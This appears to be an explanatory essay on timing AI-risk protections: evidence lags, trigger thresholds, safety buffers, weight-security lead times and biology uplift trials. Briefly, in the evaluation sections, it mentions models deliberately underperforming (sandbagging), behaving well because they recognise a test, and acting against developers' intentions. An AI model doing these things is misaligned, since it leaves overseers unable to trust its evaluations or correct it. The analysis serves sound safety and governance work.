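# Using early evidence of a technology's risks to speed up protection, and what to do when risks arrive sooner than expected

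## Why early evidence of risk matters, and why it may come too late

People study a technology's risks to find out whether it could do serious harm and, if so, when. The timing matters because protection takes time to build. Suppose a government needs twelve months from the day it decides to act to get a protective measure working (its lead time), and the harm is nine months away. If the government decides today and works at its normal pace, the public will be exposed to the harm for three months before the measure works.

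The gap would close if the government learned of the danger three months sooner, if it did twelve months' work in nine, or if whoever controls the technology held it back for three months. But nobody can get an earlier warning after the fact, so somebody has to fund the search for early evidence before knowing whether it will turn anything up.

### The argument and what it assumes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. It defers work on some risks until more is known about the capabilities involved, because further evidence may show that a worry is unfounded or suggest a better way to deal with it. But that evidence may also show that the harm is near, which would give people time to prepare protections.

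In the opening case, without any research, the government notices the danger in month eight and finishes its work in month twenty, leaving the public unprotected for eleven months. With a study in hand today, that gap shrinks to three months, and it disappears if the study alarms ministers enough that they find a way to save three months of work. Early evidence of risk is therefore worth having even when it comes too late for complete protection.

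The argument has three premises:

1. The evidence comes before the harm, with enough time left to use it.
2. The people who can order protection believe the evidence.
3. Those people can get protection working faster than they had planned.

Some harms give no sign before they happen, so the first evidence is the harm to the first victims. AI risks can be especially hard to foresee because models learn their abilities from data, rather than having developers write them in by hand. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, so a warning sign may be visible only to their own staff. The evidence lag is the time between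 something becoming true of a technology and decision-makers having evidence of it. The Google DeepMind researchers are more hopeful. They expect to foresee the risks they have deferred before those risks turn into harm, but this depends heavily on safety research speeding up in parallel.

Decision-makers may also have the evidence and not believe it. *Managing AI Risks* (2023) recalls that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and warns that decades could be too long for AI. The comparison is loose, since disbelief was only one cause of that delay and the cost of acting was another. A more specific obstacle for AI is that officials have little to check a claim against when they hear that a model is safe or dangerous. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), companies largely design the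 safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. Companies also have a stake in what they claim, because one that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

Finally, some protection cannot go faster, so early evidence helps only by letting the work start sooner. More money and staff shorten a project when it consists of tasks that people already know how to do and can divide among themselves. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, as Bengio and colleagues point out, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. Nobody can schedule a discovery, and the United Nations panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. Other protections are possible only for a limited time. Once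 a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) for anyone to download, nobody can recall them.

Early evidence may also be too weak to persuade people. Stronger evidence usually takes longer to collect, and waiting for it delays building the protection. A government that can install a protection in two months can wait longer for proof than one that needs twelve. Shortening this lead time is therefore useful even before any warning has come.

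### Two meanings of "faster than expected"

People say a harm came "faster than expected" both when it arrives earlier than forecast and when it arrives before the protection against it. Either can easily happen without the other. The figures in the table are invented and show months from today.

| Forecast date of harm | Actual date of harm | Protection ready | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 24 | 12 | A year earlier than the forecast, and the public has protection |
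| 9 | 9 | 12 | Exactly on the forecast, and the public has none for three months |
| 18 | 9 | 12 | Earlier than the forecast and earlier than the protection |
| 9 | 15 | 12 | Later than the forecast, and the public has protection |

The forecaster in the opening case correctly predicted that the harm would come in month nine, but the protection was still late. Where the forecast was eighteen months, the error itself probably did damage, because a government that expects to have eighteen months sees no reason to hurry work that takes twelve.

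There are examples of both meanings in AI. The United Nations panel notes that several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. The forecasts were wrong, but nobody needed protection from this result. When the United Nations (2026) released the panel's work in July, it announced that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. This claim about protection could be true even if every forecaster had been right. To argue that protection will be late because AI surprised the experts, one also needs to know how long the protection takes.

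### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that those effects exist or will occur, and can change the technology to prevent them. Collingridge thought that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can still change the technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow".

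His example was the car. In 1908 anyone could have changed its design or the rules for its use with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Later generations could see the damage but could change little. This is partly because a mature technology is tied to many others, so changing one means changing the rest. There is also a political reason. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, identifies the obstacle as the groups that form around a technology and develop an interest in keeping it.

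Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo easily. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies, such as keeping several technical options open so that society does not depend on any one of them.

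Croy raises a good objection to the remedy. The ability to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge had denied that anyone could have such an idea early in a technology's life. Croy answers that knowledge comes by degrees. No one could foresee much about the car in 1908, but people in 1990 could foresee a good deal about the electric car, and many technologies are partly foreseeable in the same way. If Croy is right, early evidence can be partial and still good enough to act on.

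Correcting mistakes also works only if society can withstand the first one. For severe harms, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejects "observe and mitigate", the policy of waiting for conclusive evidence before responding. Collingridge's advice still applies to the protective measures themselves. A government acting on thin evidence does better to choose measures it can easily withdraw.

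### The evidence dilemma

The version of this problem that dominates current discussion of AI comes from the International AI Safety Report, a series that governments started after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who must make decisions about a new technology before there is strong scientific evidence of its benefits or risks. Acting too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious damage.

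Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers holding information that outsiders lack. For instance, tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave once people use it. Market competition and slow institutions make matters worse, and would do so even if the evidence were good. The report series also lags behind the evidence. The February 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025. After the first edition in January 2025, its lead writers published an interim update because one report a year could not keep up, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl admitted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

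Earlier wording in the series described the danger of waiting more strongly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes a passage saying that waiting could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if AI capabilities advance in sudden leaps. A sudden leap would leave no time to collect evidence before the risks arrived.

In July 2026 the United Nations panel, forty scientists and experts whom the General Assembly had called for the year before, restated the dilemma with an emphasis on timing. Policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but by the time they have it, the moment for those decisions may have passed. UN News (2026), summarising the panel for the public, described a slightly different problem, in which the technology may already have moved on, leaving regulators with good evidence about a system no longer in use.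 Both problems can occur, and they call for different remedies. The panel's statement is not independent confirmation of the February statement, because Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the panel.

The panel judges the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", mostly because measurement could improve through harder and more realistic tests, methods for inspecting what goes on inside a model, and monitoring after release. These would shorten the evidence lag, but the panel says that few organisations have invested enough in the tests, outside inspectors would need deeper access to closed models, and no common standard exists for analysing how people use released ones. Monitoring after release also starts only when the public is already exposed, so it suits harms that begin small and grow but is poorly suited to a single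 sudden catastrophe. None of these measures makes protection quicker to build. Another response is to decide before the evidence arrives, through if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have stated protections in place if a model reaches a stated capability.

### The terms in which people measure AI risk

A *frontier AI model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing prose, programming computers and answering questions in chemistry. The definition of "frontier" is relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, as more capable ones appear. The threshold that matters for protection, the *danger level*, is fixed. It is the capability at which a technology makes a given serious harm likely unless protection is in place.

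Testers run a *capability evaluation* to see how close a model is to that level. They try to get the model's best performance and measure what it can do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, separates this from whether a model behaves as its makers intended. Even an obedient model can be dangerous if it obeys a malicious user.

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a harmful task with a tool than without it. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the AI model with people who have, say, only the internet. A model may correctly answer many questions about a dangerous subject and still provide little uplift if a search engine would have helped the same people nearly as much.

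A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks and then record how often the model succeeds at tasks of each length. A model with a time horizon of two hours at a 50% success rate completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), instead fixes the task length at one hour and gives the success rate.

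The *doubling time* is the time in which a measured capability doubles. If a time horizon is *H* today and doubles every *d* months, it reaches a higher value *D* after *d* × log₂(*D*/*H*) months. For example, if a model's horizon is two hours and the danger level for some harm is sixteen hours, the horizon must double three times to reach it. With a doubling time of four months, this takes twelve months, just as a twelve-month protection is ready. With a doubling time of three months, it takes nine, so the protection is three months late, as in the opening case. An error of one month in the doubling time can therefore determine whether the public is protected in time. The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, which is not guaranteed.

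Decisions based on such figures can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is costly action taken on a warning of harm that would not have come. A *missed warning* is a failure to act in time on signs of a harm that then occurs. Acting too early, in the sense of the evidence dilemma, is broader than a false alarm, because it includes responding to a real danger with a measure that does not work. False alarms are also hard to recognise afterwards. If a government builds a protection and no harm follows, either the protection worked or the danger was never there, and the outcome looks the same in both cases.

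## How early a warning has to come

A protection that takes twelve months to build needs more than twelve months' warning, because testers examine a technology only at intervals and need time to analyse and report their findings. The *trigger*, the observable result that starts work on the protection, has to be far enough below the danger level to allow for the building time and these delays.

### The lead-time rule

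*T* is the longest time that can pass between a technology reaching the trigger and the protection working. It is the sum of the interval between tests, the evidence lag and the lead time. The full interval is included because a model may cross the trigger the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. The evidence lag here covers only the delay after that next test, so that no time is counted twice.

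If a capability doubles every *d* months, it doubles *T*/*d* times in *T* months. The protection is therefore ready in time only if the trigger is no higher than this:

trigger = danger level × 2^(−*T*/*d*)

Suppose the lead time is eight months, the evidence lag is one month and testers run tests every three months, so *T* is twelve months. The table gives the trigger for three doubling times, all close to ones researchers have measured for AI. The last column assumes the danger level is a time horizon of sixteen hours. The delays and the danger level are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

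| Doubling time | Doublings in 12 months | Trigger as a share of the danger level | Trigger as a time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5 | 35% | 5.7 hours |
| 4.7 months | 2.6 | 17% | 2.7 hours |
| 4 months | 3 | 12.5% | 2 hours |

If capability doubles every four months, the government has to start work when the best model has one eighth of the dangerous level of capability. Someone looking at such a model could easily conclude that the danger is remote.

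The rule also shows which delays are worth shortening. If the doubling time is four months and testers run their tests monthly instead of quarterly, *T* falls to ten months and the trigger rises from 12.5% to 18% of the danger level. Keeping the tests quarterly but halving the lead time to four months raises the trigger to 25%. A higher trigger makes a false alarm less likely, because a model closer to the danger level provides better evidence.

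Like any calculation from a doubling time, this one assumes steady exponential growth. It also assumes that people can state the danger level on the same scale as the test results, which is already difficult. The AI company Anthropic admits in its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

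### What happens when growth is faster than planned

Suppose the government believes the doubling time is eight months and sets the trigger at 35% of the danger level, about one and a half doublings below it, to leave twelve months for putting protection in place. If the doubling time is really four months, the danger level arrives in six months. The protection is then six months late, even though everyone followed the plan on time.

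Underestimating the doubling time does less damage than overestimating it. If the government plans for a doubling time of four months and the real one is eight, it starts work at 12.5% of the danger level and has twenty-four months to do twelve months' work, so it pays for the protection a year before anyone needs it. When the harm is severe and the protection is fairly cheap, it makes sense to plan for the shortest doubling time the evidence allows.

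Growth may also speed up after the trigger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, considers it plausible that AI systems will automate research and help build better AI systems, in an accelerating loop. The paper assumes that capabilities will rise without large jumps as developers gradually add computing power and research effort, but it makes no assumption about how fast this happens in calendar time. A developer that leaves three doublings between the trigger and the danger level could see them pass in a few weeks. Partly for this reason, the paper favours protections that developers can add quickly to the way they already build AI.

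### Why the median date is the wrong deadline

Forecasters often give a date of arrival instead of a doubling time. Suppose their median date for a harm is twenty-four months away, so it is as likely to come before then as after. They also see a 10% chance of it coming within nine months. Suppose also that the protection takes twelve months to build.

A planner who works back from the median forecast date for the harm starts building the protection in month twelve and finishes in month twenty-four. Because that date is the median, there is a 50% chance that the harm comes first. If the planner starts today, the protection is ready in month twelve, and the chance that the harm comes first falls to about 18%. This figure assumes that the forecast follows a lognormal curve, a common shape for waiting times that includes a small chance of very late dates.

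The deadline should instead be the date by which the chance of harm reaches the highest level the government will accept. If the government will accept a 10% chance, it has nine months, so a twelve-month project would finish three months late even if it started the day the forecast arrived. Measured against the median date, the same project would appear to finish a year early.

The planner might reply that she will keep watching and start early if the danger seems to be approaching. This is reasonable if a sign of the danger will appear at least twelve months before the harm and she would recognise it.

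### Precursor capabilities and safety buffers

Testers can rarely measure a dangerous ability directly. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) gives the example of an AI model that could advise a novice on building a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal experiment would be to give the model to novices and see whether they managed to produce and release such a weapon, but nobody could responsibly run it. So testers use easier tasks, such as answering questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a good substitute for an expert adviser.

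An easier ability that people expect to appear before the dangerous one is a *precursor capability*. The gap that they deliberately leave between the trigger and the danger level is the *safety buffer*. Karnofsky suggests leaving one by requiring protections when tests show that the dangerous capability is fairly near, without waiting until it is clearly present. (He uses the word "tripwire" for the dangerous capability itself, while other authors use it for the earlier warning.)

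*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a series of such tests is meant to work. If a test finds no precursor, the developer assumes that it can safely make the model somewhat more capable. This assumption becomes less certain as the model improves, so the developer has to test again before the model leaves the range assumed to be safe.

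The buffer also has to allow for errors in the tests. If testers get only half of a model's real performance out of it, the model is one doubling ahead of their measurement. With a doubling time of four months, the warning comes four months late, and the trigger in the example has to fall from 12.5% to about 6% of the danger level to make up for it. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers and governments to leave margins of safety for errors in estimating a risk and for doubts about how well the protection will work.

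In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, a member of Anthropic's stress-testing team acknowledged that the company's testers had got significantly less performance out of its models than was possible. The team member still thought the risk was low, because the models were so far from the thresholds that better testing would not have put them across. This is an insider's judgement without published numbers, but it shows how a wide buffer can allow for tests that underestimate what a model can do.

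### Buffers and test intervals in developers' policies

According to Barnett and Thiergart, the first versions of Anthropic's policy and of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* explicitly discussed a safety buffer. They think OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's revised 2024 policy implicitly depended on one.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* describes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, apparently the one from October 2024. Under that version, the company would do a comprehensive assessment once six months had passed since the last one, or once "effective compute" had grown more than fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power that goes into a model, counting improvements in algorithms as extra computing power. The post criticises Anthropic for promising only to check "routinely" whether either limit had been reached, instead of promising an assessment at least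 every six months.

Having two limits was sensible because the rate of progress determines which one comes first. Anthropic's current policy gives an illustration in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, fourfold growth takes between seven and eight months, so the six-month limit comes first. The policy illustrates progress at double that rate with 81-fold growth in a year. Fourfold growth then takes less than four months, so the compute limit requires an earlier test.

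In the current version, 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Because this schedule depends only on the calendar, effective compute could grow ninefold between two reports in the year of 81-fold growth. Anthropic partly makes up for this by also promising extra analyses. It will publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from acting against human intentions or from automating research, than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

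These intervals limit how long outsiders wait for information, and Anthropic may test its models more often than it reports on them. A government that relied on the Risk Reports alone might wait seven months, because a report can describe the position up to 30 days before publication and the next may come six months later. With a doubling time of four months, the government would have to set its trigger at 30% of the danger level, even if the protection took no time to build. The 30-day promise would raise the trigger to 84%, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes its determination, and outsiders cannot see how long that took.

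Anthropic does not quantify the distance between an early warning and its threshold for automated research, but says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that would trigger less demanding protections. Such thresholds would suit the lead-time rule well, because a developer could start the slow or easy parts of the work at a low threshold and leave the burdensome restrictions until the evidence was stronger.

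Under Google DeepMind's framework, as Karnofsky quotes it, if a model reaches the early-warning threshold before the protections are ready, the company would put further development or deployment on hold or take other steps, such as introducing more precise early-warning tests. A more precise test needs less margin for error, so it can give a developer some extra time, but it doesn't help if the margin was already small and the protections are late.

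*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes a similar warning for the whole field. It plots capability against safety and argues that the two should rise together along a 45-degree line. Where capability is far ahead of safety, a "red line" marks irreversible and catastrophic outcomes, such as those from AI that replicates itself or helps people develop weapons. A "yellow line" comes before it. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need stricter assurance and safety measures.

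The proposal doesn't specify how far apart the lines should be, and Yang and colleagues call for scientific consensus on where to draw them. Under the lead-time rule, the yellow line should come at least *T*/*d* doublings of capability before the red one. The rule also suggests a problem with using the yellow line mainly to step up testing, because if the protection takes a long time to build, construction has to start at the yellow line too.

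### How the warning can fail

Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote their paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are sceptical of the whole method. They point out that it works only if precursors exist, testers can measure them, and testers detect them before the dangerous capability emerges. They consider these assumptions poorly supported.

Tests may be too far apart to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a precursor appears at half the danger level, capability doubles every four months, and the developer tests every six months. A model that falls just short of the precursor at one test can be about 40% above the danger level by the next. Monthly tests would find the precursor at least three months before the model reaches the danger level, which is enough time for a protection that takes two months but far too little for one that takes eight. Even constant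 testing would give only four months' warning, because the precursor appears just one doubling before the danger level.

A model might also gain the dangerous capability without the expected precursor, or gain both at once from a single improvement. The cause could be a research breakthrough or just a better method of getting performance out of an existing model. No testing schedule would give early warning in these cases, because there would be no precursor to find before the danger arrived.

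The assumption of gradual progress in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* partly answers this. If it is right, a developer that adds computing power in modest steps should not suddenly get a vastly more capable model. But the assumption is about general capability, and one particular ability could appear abruptly even while a model's average performance improved smoothly. The precursor that testers had chosen for that ability could then fail. Barnett and Thiergart show that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

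Missing a precursor is more harmful for some risks than for others. If the risk is that people will misuse the model, a thorough test after training can still reveal the capability, and the developer can decide not to release the model, though this works only if nobody steals it first. If the risk is that the model will act against its developer's intentions, training it and using it inside the company may already be dangerous, so a test after training may come too late.

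For these reasons, Barnett and Thiergart want "conservative red lines". A developer would commit to halting development after a worrying evaluation result, at least until it could make a more principled case for safety. They would set these lines much lower than if evaluations were reliable, though they concede that nobody knows exactly how low the lines should be. Lower lines would cause more false alarms, each of which could halt a developer's work.

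### How long protections take to build

The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of *T*, and there are few published estimates of how long it takes to build protections against AI risks. The most useful ones are for protecting a model's weights from theft. A thief could run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that products then on the market could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, so developers would need measures that did not exist yet.

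The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that RAND thinks the measures needed for level 5 could take five years to put in place. These measures include hardware that decrypts the weights for use without letting them out, and completely isolated networks for training and research. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also gives five years, but that figure may come from RAND.

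The rule is unworkable for a protection with a lead time of five years. Even if tests were continuous and evidence arrived at once, the trigger would have to be set at about half of one per cent of the danger level for a doubling time of eight months, and at about one part in 33,000 for a doubling time of four months. No capability evaluation could detect a danger that early. The decision to start work on such a protection therefore has to be based on a forecast or on a general policy of being prepared.

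Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, try to get round this by splitting the lead time into preparation done in advance and a shorter activation period. They belong to a task force, founded in March 2025, that works with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate level 5 security within six months of choosing to. The first draft of its standard therefore concentrates on work that companies must plan years ahead, such as building secure facilities, buying hardware and developing the ability to vet staff. Security features in AI chips also take years to develop, so companies have to approach manufacturers while they are still designing the chips.

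If the slow work is complete and six months of work remain, the trigger rises to 35% of the danger level with a doubling time of four months, again ignoring delays in testing and reporting. Tests might provide useful information at that level. Companies must pay for the preparation before anyone knows whether they will need it, but they do not have to accept the most inconvenient restrictions until they do. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND report, proposes a national programme in the United States with the same aim.

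The dates in the standard are goals, and they may not be achievable. Thiergart and colleagues say that companies cannot yet reliably detect malicious material hidden in data from outside, and that solving this will take research breakthroughs that may not come. Companies may also be unable to vet their staff well enough without government help. When RAND described level 5, it avoided measures that required novel research, so five years could be too short for everything the task force now thinks necessary.

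Protection may also be needed before it is ready. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind an AI company close to fully automating its own research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. If OpenAI is right, the task force could meet its goal and still be a year late. How late it would be depends partly on how much protection is enough. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 across the industry, which should take less time to build than level 5 but would stop fewer attacks.

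Stealing the weights is only one way to copy what a company has achieved. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, examines how to protect the ideas behind a model. Some of its measures might also need government support and years of preparation.

Karnofsky recommends that companies work backwards from such estimates. A company that expects a dangerous capability in a certain number of years can decide how many people it needs to have the protections ready by then. He reports that Anthropic had to hire many more people for security and several other teams to have a reasonable chance of finishing one set of protections before it had models that required them.

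Nobody can say how long some protections will take to develop. Karnofsky's example is getting a model to reliably refuse dangerous requests, however users phrase them, without also refusing most harmless ones. In 2024 he called this an open problem with no guarantee of a solution within any particular time. Under the commitment he proposes, a developer would not deploy a dangerous model, or even store it, until adequate protections were in place.

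## What each kind of evidence can show, and how long it takes to get

The evidence lag partly determines how far below the danger level a trigger has to be, and it varies widely between kinds of evidence. Testers can put a list of biology questions to a new model within days, but a trial comparing what people achieve in a laboratory with and without the model can take more than a year. In the table, the lags are rough, and a worrying result is one that points towards danger.

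| Kind of evidence | What a worrying result establishes | What a reassuring result establishes | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick knowledge test | The model knows the subject | The model is probably a poor adviser | Days |
| Task-based capability evaluation | The model can do the task | These testers, with these tools, could not get the model to do it | Days to weeks |
| Controlled uplift trial | People do better with the model | Any benefit to these users was too small for the trial to detect | Months to over a year |
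| Test of model behaviour | The model misbehaves in some conditions | The model behaved well in this test, perhaps because it recognised it | Days to weeks |
| Report of a real incident | The harm can happen outside a test | Very little | Days to months after the harm |

### Quick knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, biology novices with help from AI models scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own.

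Writing such a test is expensive, though repeating it is cheap. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that the virology test cost about $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. Models now beat most new tests within months, so a new test usually provides useful information for only a short time.

Companies used to rely on models' low scores on knowledge tests to help rule out danger. By early 2025, some models scored too high for this to work. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. But a high score shows only that the model has the knowledge, and a novice may not be able to get it out of the model or use it in a laboratory.

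### Why an easy test rules danger out better than in

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much a test result should change someone's mind. If "pass" means that the model shows the knowledge in question, the rule is:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(pass)

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that 90% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones would pass the test. Out of 100 such models, 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 40 of the 80 harmless ones would pass. So 18 of the 58 models that pass are dangerous, and a pass raises the probability of danger from 20% to 31%. Only 2 of the 42 that fail are dangerous, so a fail lowers it to about 5%.

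The pass changes little because harmless models also pass so often. People who disagreed at the start still disagree afterward. An official who started at 50% would be at 64% after the same pass.

If models improve until 99% of dangerous ones and 95% of harmless ones pass, a pass would raise the officials' estimate that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 21%. A fail would be as reassuring as before, but only about 4 models in 100 would fail, compared with 42 earlier.

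A hard test gives stronger evidence of danger when a model passes than of safety when it fails. If 60% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 75%, while a fail lowers it only to about 10%. Officials who want strong evidence of danger therefore need hard tests, which usually take longer to build and run.

### Task-based evaluations and lower bounds

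In a task-based evaluation, the model attempts a task, such as finding a flaw in a program. Success shows that it can do at least that much, but failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers didn't find the right way to bring it out.

In a 2024 example from Barnett and Thiergart, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of one common type of flaw on a software-security test called CyberSecEval 2. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The safety buffer in the earlier example allowed for testers getting only half of a model's real performance, but the first testers here got about a fourteenth.

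Nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have found the most a model can do, so even a long series of failures doesn't put an upper bound on its abilities. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills from material a user gives it. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

To assess the risk of misuse, testers only have to be better than the likely attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model, so they can manage without a true upper bound on its abilities. A developer's testers have some advantage because they can use versions without safety training or train a model specifically for the dangerous task. They lose most of this advantage if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them. The advantage also matters less against a hostile state, whose abilities testers can only guess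 at. If the worry is that the model will act on its own, comparing testers with human attackers doesn't help, because the model might use abilities that no human has found.

These evaluations need skilled staff, computing power and a secure place to run them. UK AISI has released software that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, so that testers can use their computing power where the uncertainty is greater. In October 2026, UK AISI described security changes to its own evaluations and the work that remained.

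Testing has to be quick because, according to METR, companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to the planned release. Outsiders may wait much longer for the results. AISI began evaluating frontier models in November 2023 but did not publish an analysis of the trends until December 2025.

### A randomized trial in a laboratory

A controlled trial measures a model's effect on the people who use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement, which the evidence does not always support. The largest laboratory trial so far shows that this caution was justified.

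*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the non-profit Active Site. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model how someone could make a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers who assessed the work did not know which group each sample came from.

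The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured the models. The assisted group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the assisted group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though even this fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The assisted group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks, a larger share of the assisted group reached the step.

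Since few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimate that a novice with a model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

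### How much the null result proves

The trial was too small to reliably detect differences between the groups at the low success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the assisted group to complete the core tasks. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

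Officials can use Bayes' rule and these figures to work out how much the trial's negative result should change their estimate of the risk. Suppose they had thought there was a 20% chance that the models tripled a novice's odds and an 80% chance that they made no difference. Suppose also that a useless model would have a 5% chance of a positive result. The negative result should then lower their 20% to about 7%. If they had instead given a 20% chance to a doubling, it should fall only to about 14%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

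METR reports that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

But the trial may have underestimated how much the models could help someone more skilled at using them. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the assisted group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The trial also made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker, who would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory.

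*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task to find out why the models had helped so little. One popular explanation was a lack of "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people learn only by doing experiments. The original analysis counted 56 people in the assisted group as having requested the right materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 of them went on to use the right DNA fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the practical work could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

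Wrong advice from the models therefore explains some of the failures that people had blamed on poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If so, the trial is less reassuring about newer models. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, so their judgements are not independent.

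### Other uplift studies and the cost of waiting

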